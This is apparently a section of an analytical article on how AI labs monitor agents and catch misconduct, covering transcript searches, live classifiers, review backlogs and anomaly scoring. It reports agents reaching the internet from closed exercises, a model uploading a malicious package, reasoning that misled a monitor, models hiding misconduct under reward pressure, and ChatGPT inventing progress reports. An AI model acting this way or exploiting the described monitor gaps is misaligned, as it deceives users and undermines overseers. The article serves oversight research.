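In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the agent had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. No scoring method could have caught it, because these transcripts were never scanned.

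The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts from its security testers, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The first stage, the scan for signs of internet access, passed 1.9% of them to Claude.

A public address is a contextual anomaly in an environment that should be closed, and it deserves attention there. Such signs are not harms in themselves, though, and they don't measure rarity. Many harmless transcripts in the mixed collection that Anthropic searched contained a public address. A detector with a record of which environments should be closed could have ranked these transcripts much more precisely, but somebody would have had to create that record for each environment first.

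The wider search found no further serious incidents, which is only partly reassuring. Even if the four incidents were independent, a search that found all of them could still miss up to 53% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. They weren't independent, because one outside partner had built all the exercises, so the search is better evidence about incidents of this type than about other types.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

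Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have stopped the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, which the company had switched off for the exercises, would have blocked all three main incidents. The classifiers that check for dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. The monitors of written reasoning misjudged one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site.

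In an incident with Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, according to Diario TI. Anthropic found something similar when it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of single tool calls without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the model had been during the incident to take the output as coming from a real system.

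Extra context therefore made this monitor worse, although a judge model usually needs context to tell a forbidden action from a permitted one. One remedy is to run the judge twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and have a person review the cases where the two verdicts differ. Another is to check network logs, as in OpenAI's third layer, because they record where a connection went regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

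An anomaly score based on tool calls and network traffic also wouldn't depend on the agent's explanations, which is an advantage over a judge model. But it wouldn't necessarily have flagged this incident. Attacks are routine in hacking exercises, so the score would have needed a feature for something unusual in that setting, such as publishing a package to a public site.

If a model earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, as OpenAI has observed in training. OpenAI now leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training session, and keeps the session in the training data. A company that trained against an anomaly score might likewise teach its models to misbehave in ways that look ordinary.

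### Where cases wait for people

Anthropic's new live classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, who then only has to decide whether the alert was right.

Anthropic scans its training environments, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns, for flaws that reward cheating. During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. People had to judge every flag, and by spring new environments were arriving faster than the company could check them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct flag as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

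Most of the studies with a fixed review budget assumed that reviewers make no such mistakes. Anthropic's account shows that they do, but doesn't include a rate. The account is also about environments, not sessions. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a session misses one incident, while a flawed environment can affect a model for as long as the environment is in use.

METR concluded in October that human review at Anthropic ran days behind, according to Diario TI. The same article says one of the company's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that Anthropic detected it 72 days later, on 28 September.

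Google DeepMind tested a prototype monitor on about a million tasks carried out by coding agents. Most of the events it flagged were misunderstandings or overeager work, not deliberate misconduct. The prototype became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, one of the company's agents. Google DeepMind proposes judging such systems by their coverage, ability to detect misconduct and response time.

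| System | Records read | Flagged | Reached people | Time to reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding agents, five months to March 2026 | Tens of millions | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | – |
| OpenAI, four layers, October 2026 | – | – | – | Typically 15 minutes for top alerts |
| Anthropic, routine monitors | – | About 100,000 a week | About 50 a week | Days |
| Anthropic, search after the incidents | 481 million | 9.2 million | – | Up to seven months after the incident |
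| Google DeepMind, prototype | About 1 million | – | – | – |

Pistillo and colleagues reported that people at Anthropic read about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's early monitor raised so few alerts that staff could handle all of them. These figures don't show which company detects more, because a strict cutoff also produces a short list. A team with seven alerts a day can read them in any order, but when people can read only one flag in 2,000, the ranking largely determines which incidents they find.

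An anomaly score could help to order those 100,000 flags. A monitor has already judged each transcript suspicious, so fewer harmless oddities should remain, and harm is more common than in the full log. The score could put unfamiliar cases ahead of repeated examples of a known fault. For example, if 60,000 of the flags came from the same harmless misunderstanding, those transcripts would be nearly identical and would get low scores.

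### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Some of the companies' tools search for problems that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic introduced an early one, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, and a program embeds the summaries and groups similar ones. A language model then names each group, so staff can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam.

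To protect privacy, Clio shows only groups that include a minimum number of users. It could show a thousand copies of a scam as a group, even if an anomaly score rated each copy as normal. An anomaly score could rank a single theft high on a list of unusual sessions, but the theft would not appear in Clio. A team worried about both widespread and isolated misuse would need both tools.

#### Conversations that upset the user

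*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used users' reactions to find problems. Judge models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood got worse. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause the change, quoted the evidence, rated the severity from 0 to 7, and grouped the problems by theme.

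Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. In one, a user ambiguously asked for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. A judge would have struggled to spot this fault without the user's complaint. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

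Violations being twice as likely when the mood worsens is only a modest gain for reviewers. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of the violations, and the other 82% would be in conversations where the mood didn't worsen. If the same ratio held for the assistant's 20 harmful sessions a day, reviewers who read 200 sessions a day with a worsening mood would find a harmful one about every 137 days, compared with every 250 days in a random audit.

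The same signal is more useful for common faults. If 1% of the other conversations break a rule, reviewers would find about two violations in 200 randomly chosen conversations and about four in 200 conversations with upset users. The grouped results also reproduced differences between models that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. This supports using the method to find patterns across many conversations.

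A user's mood is also a poor indicator of misuse, because a person who gets the help they wanted with a fraud has no reason to be upset. One conversation in the study involved a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch, because the judge flagged the conversation only for the distress described in the message, which it misattributed to the user.

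More capable judge models did better. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which did better than the older o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also the closest to those of human experts. The test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, so the F1 scores would probably be lower on ordinary conversations.

#### Sampling with a cheap classifier

OpenAI has also announced LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), a sampling method that combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. Its name suggests that a reasoning model labels some conversations, a logistic classifier learns from their embeddings which others are likely to matter, the reasoning model labels a new batch that the classifier helped to choose, and the cycle repeats.

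If LASER works like that, it resembles AI², with a reasoning model in place of the analyst. The classifier would take almost no compute to run. With embeddings of 768 numbers, scoring a million conversations takes 768 million multiplications, about a tenth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs for one token. But the classifier would also miss the same kinds of cases as AI²'s, unless some of each batch is chosen at random or by anomaly score.

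#### Watching totals instead of sessions

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff also track changes in the number of misconduct flags from one training step to the next during reinforcement learning, to catch new behaviour early. Each flag comes from a monitor that looks for known problems, but a sudden rise in flags is an anomaly in a time series, much like those in the StrAD benchmark. This is the closest to ordinary anomaly detection of all the uses of logs that these companies describe.

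Staff can see from a rise in the total number of flagged sessions that something changed, but not which session to read. The rise can also have a harmless cause, such as a new batch of harder tasks. A few serious incidents would hardly change the total. If monitors normally flag 1,000 sessions per step, random variation alone is about 32 either way, so staff couldn't detect seven additional harmful runs from the total.

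The same post gives a reason to build baselines from logs of real use. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about what an evaluation was testing respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Test sessions can therefore differ from real ones even when the task looks the same. A detector that learned normal behaviour from test logs could flag ordinary customer sessions as unusual, or treat a fault common in tests as normal.
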